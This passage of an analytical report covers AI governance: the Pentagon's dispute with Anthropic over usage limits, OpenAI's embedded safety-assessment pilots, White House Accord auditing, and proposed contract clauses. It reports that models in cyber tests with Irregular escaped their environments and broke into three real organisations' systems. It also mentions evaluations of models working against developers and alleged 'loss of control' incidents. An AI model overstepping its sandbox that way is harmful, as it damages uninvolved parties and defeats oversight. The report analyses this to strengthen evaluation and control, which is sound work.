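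On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. Under the two rulings, both provisional, the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its contracts while other agencies could go on using Claude. Lin's ruling gave Anthropic some protection from punishment, but it did not require anyone to buy from a company whose terms they disliked.

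### Whether a supplier should be able to forbid lawful uses

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the armed forces, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. A commander also can't rely on a tool whose maker might object halfway through an operation. Another supplier might have different scruples and refuse to let its model help with nuclear deterrence or border control.

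Anthropic replied that the law has not caught up with the technology. American agencies can legally buy some location and browsing data from commercial brokers. Using it to follow millions of people used to require more analysts than any agency had, but a capable model could do much of that work. Anthropic also argued that current models were too unreliable to choose weapons targets on their own, and a manufacturer is well placed to know the limits of its product.

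The Pentagon's worry about interrupted operations applies much more to a supplier that approves each use as it arises than to one that lists its exceptions before signing a contract. Anthropic did the latter, and listed only two. The Pentagon could reject them and buy elsewhere, as it promptly did. If every capable supplier insisted on the same exceptions, a few companies would in effect be setting military policy, and the argument from democracy would be much stronger.

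OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. According to the extracts it published, the weapons limit applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording in March that more explicitly prohibited deliberately using the system to spy on Americans.

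The reference to Pentagon policy weakens the limit, since the Pentagon can rewrite its policy without asking OpenAI. The practical terms may protect OpenAI better. OpenAI kept the models on cloud servers, ran its own safety filters and had security-cleared staff involved in the work, so it would have something to withhold in a dispute. The direct contract also settled whose terms applied, which had been unclear when the Pentagon used OpenAI's models through Azure in 2023.

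By June the government was both Anthropic's opponent in court and a reviewer of its new model. The Decoder suggests that tension with the Pentagon was a likely factor in the withdrawal of Fable, though that is speculation, and a different department issued the directive. Still, a safety objection from a government with a motive for reprisal invites the same suspicion as one from a commercial rival. Giving the review to an agency that buys nothing from AI companies would reduce that suspicion, as would publishing the agency's reasons.

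### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. One was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

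OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
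| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because the information is unfavourable.

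A similar rule covers publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just to hide bad news. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms appear in extracts quoted by thezvi.

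Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project, due to start in early December. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will take no payment, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

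These agreements improve on some earlier work. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post METR published. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site, or at most 18 working days between them. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will have about 500 working days.

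### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce wrote that its own access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had wanted outside researchers to have, ideally, the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

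The limits on assessors' access to employees and their messages may matter most. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

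Suppose 40 people work on a model and four of them know about a fault. An assessor who interviews ten people chosen at random has a 70% chance of meeting at least one of those four. If the company chooses the ten, the chance could be far lower even if the company isn't hiding anything, because managers may pick people who are senior, articulate and confident in the work.

Employees may also be wary of talking. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside researchers in the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support his point that the company promised more than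 it is doing.

The projects' limited scope matters just as much. thezvi notes that none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures and commitments. An assessor could therefore report that OpenAI's tests are excellent without checking whether OpenAI ran them before its last launch. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 would partly address this, since OpenAI intends to provide information on how test results affect release decisions.

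thezvi's verdict seems fair: the pilots are worthwhile, OpenAI chose credible organisations when nobody forced it to, and the arrangement does not keep Altman's promise. Goodfire's role is the hardest to call independent, because its findings are mainly for the people whose models it studies.

### A right to publish is not a right to block

None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a release. Suppose Transluce finds on 10 December that one of OpenAI's tests misses a common form of deception, and OpenAI plans to launch a model on the 15th. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January, and it must then send its report to OpenAI, which can request redactions. The public might not read about the faulty test until two months after the launch. If the deceptive model was still internal when Transluce studied it, the report couldn't mention those results.

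Publishing a report still puts some pressure on a company. A company that expects an embarrassing report may fix the problem first, and regulators and customers can act on what they read. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Independent reports could become evidence in similar cases. But all of this takes time, and some harms can't be undone.

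Transluce has one faster route, through the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce will give the committee its complete findings and can also bring it disputes about its own access. The committee doesn't have to act on what Transluce reports, but it will at least hear it from someone other than OpenAI's management.

Giving evaluators a veto has drawbacks. A company would probably show less to someone who could stop its launch, and an evaluator that wrongly blocked a product might face a ruinous lawsuit. Small nonprofit evaluators also have their own biases and funders. Partners could instead let an evaluator's warning pause a release until someone with authority has read it, so the evaluator never has to make the final decision.

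### Auditors under the White House Accord

OpenAI presented the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page accord on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

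The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The company decides what its controls are intended to do. If it designs a filter to catch 60% of dangerous requests and the filter catches 60%, the control is operating as intended. The Accord doesn't clearly require the auditor to also ask whether 60% is good enough.

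The Accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. It creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Auditors report to the board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find, but the clauses neither give anyone the power to stop a release nor require the company to publish the findings.

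The pilots fit these modest terms fairly well, which may be why OpenAI cited the Accord rather than Altman's pledge. A distributor gets little from the Accord or the pledge. Microsoft did not sign the Accord, which does not entitle business partners to see an auditor's report. Partners who want to read these reports will have to ask for that right in their contracts.

### The tests with Irregular

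An outside evaluator can also help cause an accident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, by the end of September it had reported four cases in which models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other people's systems. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents.

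Anthropic worked with Irregular, a firm that assesses what AI models can do in cyberattacks, on the tests that reached real companies. Such tests are safe only if the model can't reach anything outside the exercise, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular confirmed this before starting. The companies whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part and could not have known that they needed protection.

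It was in effect a bypass, but there is no sign that either party wanted to avoid the check. Two competent organisations can easily leave a gap like this when each assumes the other has dealt with it.

Suppose a company working alone forgets to confirm the isolation 10% of the time. If two companies relax because they share the job, as two reviewers might, and each independently forgets 40% of the time, both will forget 16% of the time, making the shared check less reliable than one company working alone.

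The remedy takes little effort. Each company should name a person who inspects the environment and signs before the test starts, without relying on the other company's word. Someone should also have the job of watching the test and the authority to end it, and the contract should specify who tells an outside organisation if a model reaches its systems. Otherwise the two companies may repeat the mistake, each waiting for the other to make an awkward decision.

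### Additions to the search trial agreement

The partners could add these paragraphs.

25. An assessor whom both parties have appointed may enter an objection in the register. The release stops after two hours unless both heads of safety have recorded why it can continue. The timetable then applies as usual.
26. Both parties may read an assessor's full report as soon as the assessor delivers it. Neither may remove a finding because it is unfavourable.
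27. Before a safety test begins, the party or firm that runs it and the developer of the model must each inspect the test environment and confirm in the register that the model cannot reach outside systems. The test may not start without both entries.
28. A government's approval, or its silence, does not replace a party's approval. A party that receives a government order or request about a release must tell the other within 24 hours, and say which of the two it is, unless the law forbids this.
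29. If a customer, including a government, asks to remove a limit that the approval names, the request is for a waiver and needs both parties' consent, even if the use is lawful.

Paragraph 25 lets the assessor impose a pause but not a veto. If the two heads of safety overrule a sound warning, the record will show who did it and why, and the dispute still escalates according to the timetable.

Under paragraph 28, a developer that received a directive like Anthropic's on a Friday evening would have to tell the distributor by Saturday evening. That may be too late for a ban that takes effect at once, so the distributor should keep the old model ready. It should also check in advance whether the old model could fall under the same order, because a government can withdraw both models.
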